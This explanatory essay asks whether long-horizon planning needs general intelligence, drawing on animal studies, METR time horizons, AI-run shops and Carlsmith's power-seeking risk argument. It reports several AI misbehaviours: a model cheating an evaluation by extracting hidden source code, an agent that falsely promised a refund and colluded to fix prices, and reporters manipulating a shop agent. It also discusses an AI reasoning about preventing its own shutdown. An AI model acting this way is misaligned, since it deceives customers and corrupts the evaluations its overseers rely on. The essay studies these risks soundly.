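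The participants were also all students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, and this lowers correlations further. The researchers did not define a single measure of success beforehand, so two mayors with reasonable but different ideas of the town's well-being could get different scores.

Matthias Stadler and colleagues combined 47 later studies in a 2015 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.43 between intelligence test scores and performance in simulations. At that correlation, a person who scores higher than 84% of people on an intelligence test can expect to beat about two thirds of people in a simulation. The zero result from Lohhausen was therefore probably misleading, but 0.43 is still well below what the identity claim predicts, even allowing for some remaining measurement error.

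The correlation is higher for newer tests, in which each person controls several small systems in turn instead of one large one. Greiff, Stadler and colleagues (2017), in *Sometimes More is Too Much*, contrast these tests with the Tailorshop, an older simulation of a shirt factory. Several short problems give a more reliable score than one long problem, so the higher correlation fits the measurement-error explanation. But the newer tests are also more like intelligence tests, since each system has only a few variables and takes minutes to work out. Researchers may have raised the correlation partly by removing the size and length that made Lohhausen interesting.

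These studies have little bearing on the requirement claim. A student with a below-average score who governs Lohhausen well still speaks a language, reads other people's intentions and can learn to cook. The differences in intelligence among the mayors are tiny compared with the gap between any of them and a route planner. The Swedish executives' test scores have the same limitation. Lohhausen was also a closed domain, even if the mayors didn't know its rules.

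### Jays, ravens, beavers and spiders

Animals vary much more than people do, so they are a better place to look for a planner with narrow abilities. But behaviour that prepares for the future may involve no planning. A squirrel born in spring stores nuts before its first winter, so it can't be relying on memories of an earlier one. To find out whether an animal is planning, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes sensibly.

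Western scrub-jays hide food and recover it later. In an experiment that Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues published in 2007, jays spent alternate mornings in two rooms and got breakfast in only one of them. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them pine nuts that they could hide in either room. The birds hid about three times as many in the room where they had gone without breakfast as in the other. In a second experiment, the jays always got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. They tended to hide peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room.

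The jays had no chance to learn this by trial and error during the test, so they seem to have been planning for the next morning. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected that the jays might have hidden food where they remembered being hungry, without thinking about tomorrow. That explains the second experiment less easily, since neither room left the jays hungry, but an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food around would explain it. Even if the jays were planning, they were doing something their species has evolved to do. They may plan flexibly only about where to put food, and only about a day ahead.

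Ravens' planning is harder to explain as a specialized skill. In a 2017 study, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone tool, though wild ravens don't normally use tools. They took the box away and later offered the birds a tray with the tool and several useless objects. The ravens chose the tool about four times in five, and used it when the box came back 15 minutes later. They did about as well with a bottle cap that they could exchange for food, even when they had to wait 17 hours to exchange it.

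Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Suddendorf objected that the ravens had got food with the tool many times during training. A bird that had come to like the tool would choose it from the tray without thinking about the box. In 2018 Johan Lind showed in computer simulations that a simple learning program, with no ability to imagine the future, would make much the same choices. If the ravens did plan, they would be evidence that planning carries over to new tasks, as the claim about general intelligence suggests it should. A fairer test would give them a problem they had met only once and several objects that had all earned them food before, only one of which would help this time.

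Beavers carry out much longer projects than either bird. A family may maintain a dam for years, and the longest one known, in northern Alberta, is about 775 metres long. A dam raises the water, which hides the entrance to the lodge and lets the beavers reach their winter food under the ice. But in experiments by the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson, beavers that had never seen a dam built one anyway. They also piled material over a loudspeaker playing the sound of running water, where a dam was useless.

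Beavers seem to build much of a dam by following a simple rule, which is to cover the place where water sounds as if it is escaping. They repair dams with some flexibility, and they may understand more than the loudspeaker experiment suggests. But people can often lower a pond by running a pipe through the dam, with its protected intake well upstream, where the beavers don't notice the water leaving. Like the index fund, beavers can keep a project going for years with very little planning, so their success is weak evidence about planners.

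The best candidate for a narrow planner in nature is *Portia*, a group of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and have brains smaller than a pinhead. Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson put a *Portia* on a raised perch, from which it could see prey and two winding routes, only one of which led to the prey. To start along either route, the spider had to climb down and lose sight of the prey, and sometimes it had to walk away from the prey first. After looking over the routes from the perch, the spiders chose the correct one more often than they would have by chance. They seem to work out at least part of the route beforehand and remember it, which meets the definition of planning.

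*Portia* can also improvise. When it creeps onto another spider's web, it plucks the silk in various patterns and repeats the ones that draw the owner closer. It has no fixed list of forest branches or prey movements to work from, so it lives in the open world as much as a person does. But it has no comparable skill outside hunting and moving around.

So planning as such doesn't require general intelligence, even outdoors. But *Portia*'s detours take only minutes or hours, and natural selection has narrowed its problem over millions of years, much as NASA's engineers narrowed Remote Agent's. The spider inherits eyes and habits that pick out prey, routes and danger, and can ignore nearly everything else. If humans cleared the forest and strung electric cables across it, the spider's inherited sense of what matters might be useless, and it couldn't work out a new one.

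### Foresight as a theatre company

In *The evolution of foresight* (2007), Suddendorf and Corballis proposed that people plan by *mental time travel*, reliving past events and imagining future ones. They thought this combines several abilities rather than being a separate skill, and compared it to putting on a play.

| Part of the theatre | Mental ability | Use in opening the clinic |
|---|---|---|
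| Stage | Holding a scene in mind | Keeping the floor plan and the delivery date in view together |
| Playwright | Combining familiar elements in new ways | Imagining a power cut during the first weekend |
| Actors | Understanding oneself and other people | Predicting that the landlord will take a better offer |
| Set | Understanding physical things | Predicting how quickly an unpowered refrigerator warms up |
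| Director | Judging imagined scenes and comparing them | Deciding which of two delays is more likely |
| Executive producer | Controlling one's own behaviour | Paying for a spare alarm instead of nicer chairs |
| Broadcaster | Language | Explaining the plan to the nurses and hearing their objections |

This is the closest thing in psychology to an explanation of why planning would require general intelligence. The list includes models of self, others and physics, as the clinic plan did, and each ability is useful for much besides planning. A person with all of them could hold a conversation, repair a bicycle and learn a trade. On this account, foresight comes with general intelligence because both consist of the same abilities.

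Child development fits the idea reasonably well. In one of Suddendorf's experiments, children saw a box with a triangular lock but no key, then spent 15 minutes in another room, where they could choose one of several objects to take back. Four-year-olds tended to choose the triangular key, and three-year-olds did not. Children's language, self-control and understanding of what others believe also improve a lot at about that age. But nearly all of a child's abilities improve between three and four, so the timing can't show which ones foresight depends on.

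Brain injuries provide a more direct test. A Canadian man known as K.C. lost his memory of every event in his life after a motorcycle accident, but he kept most of his general knowledge and roughly average intelligence. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. described his mind as blank. He had lost the ability to imagine his future along with his memory of his past, which supports the idea that foresight depends on abilities with other uses. Because so much of his intelligence survived, his case is also further evidence against the identity claim.

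However, Suddendorf and Corballis's standard for animal foresight makes part of their case true by definition. They wanted animals to solve new problems after a single experience, in different settings and in more than one domain. Those conditions are sensible for ruling out inherited habits and training, but they also exclude an animal that plans brilliantly in only one domain. Any foresight that meets the standard will therefore be general. *Portia* is a case where the choice of standard matters a great deal.

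Their account also describes how people plan, and other planners may work differently. MuZero imagines future moves and compares them without a model of people and with hardly any model of the physical world. A machine could have a detailed model of one licence office and no knowledge of how to repair a bicycle.

### How far a brain can stand in for every planner

Human abilities tend to go together partly because one set of genes builds the whole brain, and because illness, schooling and nutrition each affect many abilities at once. Animals' brains also take energy to maintain, so evolution can favor using the same tissue for several purposes where possible. An engineer can build a planner without these pressures and train it only on a million clinic openings. Abilities that nearly always occur together in people could therefore be separable in a machine.

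Comparing species doesn't help much either. Humans are the only animals that clearly make multi-year plans for whatever goal they choose, and they are also the most generally intelligent, but this is only one case. Language, writing and large-scale cooperation developed in the same lineage and may account for much of both the planning and the intelligence. A nine-month clinic plan, for example, depends on calendars, contracts and written reminders, and a person without them might not be able to plan much more than a season ahead.

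The biological evidence is strongest against the identity claim, because that claim covers everyone with general intelligence and a few well-studied patients can cast serious doubt on it. The decisive case against the requirement claim would be the reverse of EVR, someone who is poor at most mental tasks but can carry out long, unfamiliar plans among other people. Savants are the obvious people to study, since they combine an exceptional skill with serious difficulties elsewhere. But they are known for music, drawing, arithmetic and naming the weekday of any date, which all have fairly stable rules, and not for running projects. The absence of such planners among savants is some evidence that people need broad abilities to carry out long plans in the open world, but an engineer might still be able to build a machine that plans this way without them.

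## Whether long-horizon skill in AI systems carries over between domains

Engineers have begun to build machines that carry out long tasks, so arguments about such machines no longer have to rest entirely on biology. If the requirement claim is right, an AI that is good at long plans in the open world should also be good at much else. The most direct evidence available is how far an AI's skill at long tasks in one domain carries over to others, although most of the tasks researchers have measured are much tidier than opening a clinic.

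### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of long-horizon skill is the *time horizon*, which the nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long skilled people need for the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to finish as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

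P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, meaning the task length at which it has a one-half chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 2/3, a model has an 80% chance of success on a 90-minute task and about a 28% chance on a 48-hour one.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

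Horizons grew quickly in 2026. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) gave 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, by March. METR updated its tasks in November, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could then finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The best models' horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

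The individual figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) also found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by extracting the hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

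The trend in METR's time horizons is more solid than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

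### Different horizons in different domains

METR's main tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they can't show whether the skill carries over to other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put results from other fields on the same scale. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of about an hour or more in programming, contest mathematics and science questions, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

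Horizons in most of these domains grew exponentially, so the gaps can also be expressed as delays. A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the weaker domain is a little over two years behind. One general ability could be driving progress in every domain and reaching some later than others. But horizons could also grow at similar rates because AI companies were increasing computing power and training data for all these domains at once.

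The gap in computer use has not stayed the same. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the main computer-use benchmark, compared with 72% for people. Most of these tasks take people only minutes, so the result doesn't establish how long a computer-use task the model could manage. But it is a reason not to assume that any gap between domains is permanent.

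Performance also varies a great deal within a single line of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI used in its own research succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. A human engineer who excelled at one of these jobs would usually be at least passable at the other.

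Those figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that in October the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the increase may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. Even so, the task length at which agents succeeded half the time seems to have been at most about four hours for this work, while METR's tasks gave a horizon of about a week, or 40 working hours.

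Much of this tenfold gap may come from how people's time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, not employees who already know it. In METR's original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in the same code. A task that METR would rate at 20 hours might therefore take a regular employee two hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons at which models succeed 80% of the time. He estimated METR horizons from the models' scores on a general index, and found them 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as on Google's. Familiarity with the project could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. The 80% horizon is also sensitive to impossible requests. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over can't be done, no model can succeed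 on more than 80% of them.

Models are also weak at work that depends on judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, for which METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the newest models came close to an acceptable standard on the design task, while models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

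These differences count against any simple link between horizon and breadth. Within months, a model's horizon on software tasks grew from a few hours to a week, but it did not become competent at the closely related job of designing tests. The differences don't refute the requirement claim, though, because METR's main tasks are self-contained, well specified and can be scored by a program, which means people have already decided what matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which has the same main title as the November report, likewise says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

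These models are better described as uneven than as narrow. A model that is excellent at debugging and mediocre at designing tests can still attempt both, and it can also draft a lease, whereas AlphaZero's chess network can plan only in chess.

### Longer runs from fewer mistakes

A model's horizon can also grow without its learning about any new subject. Suppose that every step of a task succeeds with probability p, and that one failed step ruins the whole task. The chance of getting through n steps is pⁿ, so the number of steps at which that chance falls to one half is

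n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Chance of completing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 74% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 97% |

If a model cuts its mistakes from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, it can complete runs ten times as long. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold in about a year. A year's progress could therefore come, in principle, from a model making fewer mistakes on steps it could already do.

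Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and tested how well models carry out a supplied plan. They gave each model a dictionary of five-letter words, each with an assigned number. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "chair" is 37 and "grape" is −12, the total after both words is 25. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary contains all the necessary knowledge, so any failure must be in execution.

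Nearly all the models got the first step right every time. But when they couldn't write out any reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the medium-sized models, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, although the small ones had all the knowledge the task needed.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that a model could see. With an error-free record, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes the researchers inserted, the more new ones the models made. A model's own past mistakes apparently make further mistakes more likely, which would be a serious problem for a clinic planner in month eight.

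Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn, and the next best model managed 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed at two steps without reasoning, but its reasoning version, R1, managed 200.

Sinha and colleagues concluded that people shouldn't mistake a failure of execution for an inability to plan. It is just as easy to mistake a long run of successful execution for intelligence. A ten-line program could keep adding up these numbers indefinitely, so the length of a run is weak evidence of intelligence unless the steps themselves require it.

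METR's results suggest, however, that better execution is only part of the explanation. If every step carried the same small risk of failure, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, because ln 0.8 is about a third of ln 0.5. METR's summary of the best public models in early 2026, cited in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives horizons of 12 hours at 50% and 1.5 hours at 80%. That is a ratio of eight rather than about three, though the uncertainty is large.

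A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in kind. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random slips wouldn't produce this pattern, so the model seems to have lacked something that some tasks needed and that more careful work would not have supplied. A horizon therefore measures both how reliably a model works and how much of the domain it has mastered.

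### Planning with the familiar content removed

A model may also do well on a planning problem because it has read about many similar ones. PlanBench, a set of tests that Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues first published in 2022, includes a way to check for this. In its Blocksworld problems, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by picking them up and putting them down. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules and solutions under different names. For example, picking up a block is called "attack".

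In tests reported in September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of those disguised with different wording. Earlier language models had solved almost none of the disguised problems. A conventional planning program solves both versions perfectly because it uses only the formal rules. By Thane Ruthenis's standard, which requires planning from a bare description, o1-preview had only part of general intelligence.

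In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models on problems from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the words in the problems made all the language models perform worse, but by less than in earlier studies. Reasoning models therefore seem to rely less on familiar wording, although they still benefit from it.

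A low score on a planning test doesn't always count against general intelligence. *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging* uses the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A player given 2, 5, 8 and 50 can make 411 as (50 + 2) × 8 − 5. The study's new problems were extremely difficult for the language-model methods it tested. They would be for most people too, yet a short program that tries every combination can solve the smaller ones. Countdown tests the ability to search through many possibilities, which a generally intelligent person can lack and a very narrow program can have.

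HeroBench, which Petr Anokhin and colleagues released in August 2025, tests something closer to a project. A model has to work out which equipment would defeat a particular monster in a fantasy world, gather the materials, craft the equipment and win the fight. The performance of the 25 models they tested, including versions of GPT-5, varied far more than it usually does on reasoning tests. Some models made poor overall plans, and others failed to carry out sensible ones.

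Every rule of HeroBench's world is available in advance, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet helped to found, released this collection of small video games without instructions in March 2026. People could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored below 1%.

The scoring is harsh, since it divides the number of actions a person needed by the number the player took, then squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person to finish a level gets 1%, so a low score can hide some real ability. Developers have released several generations of models since the launch, and the launch scores don't show what those models can do.

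Opus 4.6 was among the models that scored below 1% in the March results, yet it could complete half of the software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. So a system could be very good at long technical tasks and very inefficient at learning a simple new game. On Chollet's reading, long-horizon skill was clearly distinct from general intelligence in at least one domain at the time, even if later models have closed the gap.

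### Shops run by AI agents

Businesses are a better test of the claim about planning, because customers and suppliers do things that no rulebook covers. *Project Vend*, by Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, describes a test in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people restocked the shelves. Claudius started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

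Many of the losses came from misjudging people. Claudius gave discounts to customers who asked for them and sold metal cubes below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It seems to have treated shoppers as users to please, which is roughly what its training had rewarded.

Claudius also misjudged what it was. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Around the end of March, it claimed to have signed a contract in person, then promised to deliver goods itself while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. These errors clearly illustrate McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 claim that an intelligent machine's model of the world must include itself.

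In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models did better and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Some of the remaining mistakes were about the law. Claudius was ready to fix a price for a future delivery of onions until someone pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. After hearing about shoplifting, it offered to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

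Part of the improvement came from procedures. Claudius had tended to guess prices and delivery times, and Anthropic made it check them before quoting them to a customer. This supports the view that checklists can replace some broad understanding. But people at Anthropic had to notice the problems and write the procedures, so Claudius and its supervisors improved the shop together.

Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* were much harder on the agent. In late 2025, they ran a version of the shop in their newsroom and tried to manipulate the agent. They persuaded it to set prices to zero and produced forged documents from an invented board meeting. The shop lost more than $1,000. Few landlords would go to so much trouble, but anyone who runs a real business for years will meet some people who try to cheat.

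A simulation can run for longer than an office experiment and repeat the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried, but its results varied widely. In one run it treated stock as delivered before it had arrived, failed to refill the machine, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

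This breakdown began with a mistake about the physical world. The agent was wrong about where the goods were, and the problem grew because it never went back to check. Backlund and Petersson found that such breakdowns didn't coincide with the agent running out of memory. Running a shop of this kind otherwise requires little understanding of physical things, since people or the simulation handle the goods. Running a clinic that has to keep a refrigerator cold would require more.

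Opus 4.6 earned far more in a second version, which covers a simulated year. Andon Labs reported an average final balance of about $8,000 in February 2026, and estimated that a good strategy could reach roughly $63,000. The model's success partly depended on understanding other parties well enough to take advantage of them. It told a customer that a refund was on its way but never sent it, and it arranged to fix prices when it competed with other agents. These are failures of conduct, but arranging to fix prices takes some understanding of how markets work.

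In 2026 Andon Labs went further and put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. Luna chose the products and interviewed and hired staff. This is close to the clinic example, although Andon Labs had arranged the lease and supplied the money. A few months of trading can't show whether an agent can run a shop for three years.

Freelance work covers more fields than shopkeeping. For the *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and game design, which had taken professionals an average of about 29 hours each. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5% of them. Common problems were corrupted files, missing parts and poor quality. Some agents showed a weak grasp of physical objects, for example by producing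 a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Agents also failed because they didn't check whether their files would open.

That score is now more than a year old, but newer tests also find that agents fall short of professionals. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the group's standard for its employees. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) set difficult tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, and the best model scored 12%. GDPx is meant to be hard for the best models, so a low score doesn't mean that the models are useless in those fields.

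Agents in these experiments made mistakes about people, institutions, physical things and themselves, the same four subjects that the clinic planner needed to understand. This supports the part of the requirement claim that says open-world plans draw on all four, but it doesn't establish how much an agent has to know about each. Most of Claudius's mistakes were about things a shop assistant learns in the first week, and a planner could know all of those things without knowing much else.

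### Why the best planners are general-purpose models

The agents that have run these shops and the agents with the longest time horizons are all built on general-purpose language models, which can also explain a poem or translate a letter. Nobody has produced a comparable planner that knows only about shops or only about clinics. People who believe open-world planning is AI-complete can fairly point out that engineers have been trying to build narrow planners since the 1960s. Those planners worked in closed domains but failed outside them, and agents began to cope with suppliers and customers only after general-purpose models arrived.

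The rival explanation is that generality is a by-product of how companies train these models. They first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection of books, websites and computer code. This is the cheapest known way to teach it how landlords, customers and licence offices behave, and the same text happens to include cricket and poetry. Removing the irrelevant parts would take extra work and leave the company with a less useful product to sell.

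Once a general model exists, few people have a reason to build a specialist planner. Training a model from scratch can cost many millions of dollars, while a shopkeeper can rent a general one for very little. The lack of specialist planners is therefore weak evidence that nobody could build one.

When a general model outperforms a specialized one, it can be hard to tell whether broad knowledge or greater computing power is responsible. In 2023, the financial company Bloomberg released BloombergGPT, a language model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. Researchers soon found that GPT-4, which had no such specialization, did better on several tests of financial language. Its broad knowledge may have helped, but GPT-4 was also trained with far more computing power, which could explain the result by itself.

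The second stage of training explains the unevenness better than the requirement claim does. Companies use reinforcement learning at this stage, which works best when a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. The longest horizons are in the domains that are easiest to check. If long-horizon skill came mainly from general intelligence, we would expect it to depend less on whether answers can be scored automatically.

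Training on one subject sometimes helps with others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for mathematical reasoning and found that most gained little in other domains. In a controlled comparison of models trained only on mathematics problems, however, one trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other domains, while one trained to imitate written solutions often got worse at them. How much skill carries over may therefore depend on the training method as well as on what the subjects have in common.

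The two explanations are partly compatible. Broad training on text may give a model enough understanding of people and institutions to attempt a long plan, and narrower practice may then determine which plans it can finish. If so, a model needs some breadth to plan over long horizons, but a longer horizon is not evidence of greater breadth.

Researchers could test how much breadth long-horizon planning needs by trying to remove it. They could take an agent that runs shops well, train a much smaller model on records of its work, and then put the smaller model in charge of new shops. The most informative cases would be surprises missing from the records, such as a forged letter from the landlord or a new law about refrigerators, because good records would cover most of what happens in a routine week. If the small model handled those surprises as well as the original did but was still very bad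 at organizing a film festival, it would refute the claim that long-horizon planning requires breadth. If it ran the shop smoothly until the first real surprise and then failed, the original probably relied partly on its knowledge of seemingly irrelevant subjects.

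## What the answer changes in arguments about AI risk

Nobody has yet removed the broad knowledge from a good long-horizon planner to test whether it can still plan well, but some arguments about AI risk depend on the result. If planning in the open world requires general intelligence, then anyone who assumes only a capable long-horizon planner is also assuming general intelligence. Any evidence that general intelligence is far off would also be evidence that such planners are far off. Developers couldn't make a long-horizon planner safer by withholding knowledge of most subjects, because it would no longer work. They would have to shorten its horizon or limit what it can do.

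If planning can be confined to one domain, a system could be dangerous without being general. A program with knowledge only of computer networks and the people who defend them might run a year-long campaign against a company, and a test of its general ability would not reveal the danger.

Whether a system could be general without being dangerous depends on whether general intelligence and long-horizon planning are the same thing, which the brain-injury cases made doubtful. Ngo imagines an AI that loses track of its work after a week. Such an AI would be unlikely to carry out a long scheme of its own, though people could still misuse its knowledge.

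### Carlsmith's three properties

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out a careful argument for worrying about AI. Its first premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with three particular properties, and that people will have strong incentives to do so. The next is that it will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. The last are that some of these systems will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, that this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all the premises are true at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

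The three properties are:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or business and military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

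Carlsmith didn't require AGI because he wanted to pick out systems whose attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously, and he thought that being better than people at a few powerful tasks could be enough. The system could consist of many smaller ones, like Drexler's services. He also complained that when people contrast AGI with "narrow AI", they usually confuse the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. He accepted that his looser condition would include some systems that aren't very threatening.

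MuZero and AlphaZero count as agentic planners by this definition. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't, unless it produces the plan to promote some objective of its own. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the game. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars probably lacked strategic awareness too.

Carlsmith's requirement of strategic awareness brings back much of the breadth he left out of advanced capability. He suggests that a strategically aware system could predict, "about as well as humans can", what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. To do that, it would have to anticipate who would notice, what they would conclude, whom they would phone, and which machines they could disconnect. It would need models of people, institutions, physical things and itself, as the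 clinic planner did. So a system may need a good deal of general intelligence to meet Carlsmith's definition, even though the definition doesn't mention it.

The requirement claim also affects estimates of the risk. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that systems with all three properties would be possible and affordable by 2070. If every such system has to be generally intelligent, then general intelligence by 2070 must be at least as likely. Someone who thinks it much less likely should lower their estimate of the risk, but only if they accept the requirement claim. If long-horizon planning doesn't require general intelligence, slow progress towards general intelligence is much less reassuring.

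Carlsmith also considered why companies might not build these systems. Specialized systems have economic advantages, as specialized factory workers do, and may need less planning or strategic awareness. This is a good reason for some optimism about work that people can divide into short tasks. But if the requirement claim is right, no specialized system could run a year-long project for a company.

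### The charge that "intelligence" changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk is invalid. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). In the usual example, a superintelligent AI wants only to make paperclips and turns the whole Earth into them.

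Müller and Cannon think each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence. The premise about losing control concerns *general intelligence*, meaning human abilities and more of them. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

In their view, using general intelligence in both premises doesn't help the argument, because generally intelligent agents can reconsider their goals. A person brought up to care only about paperclips could think about it and decide to care about something else, and a superintelligence should be at least as capable of this.

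Using instrumental intelligence in both doesn't help either. Chess programs are already superhuman at finding means to a goal, and they threaten nobody. In the frightening scenario, a chess computer works out that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply or killed its opponents. Müller and Cannon think that looking beyond the chessboard in this way takes general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, with the general of an army, who must keep working out what the problem is. They refer to the frame problem here, and this half of their case is close to the argument from relevance.

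Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary Go program that is far better than AlphaGo. In the risk argument, the program can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They can't see why it could have the first thought but not the second.

Within months, the mathematician Olle Häggström argued in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that the program can have both thoughts but would reject the one about more important things. To decide whether another goal is better than its own, an agent needs a standard of comparison. If it cares only about paperclips, it will compare choices by how many paperclips they lead to, and switching to preserving ecosystems would nearly always lead to fewer. It would switch if a more powerful AI threatened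 to destroy it and offered 10¹⁷ paperclips for changing its mind, but it would still be doing so for the sake of paperclips.

Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, a summary of his 2024 journal article, makes a similar reply. An agent may know what morality requires and be able to change its goals, yet have no reason to change them. For example, a footballer who wants their team to win has a reason not to start wanting the other side to win.

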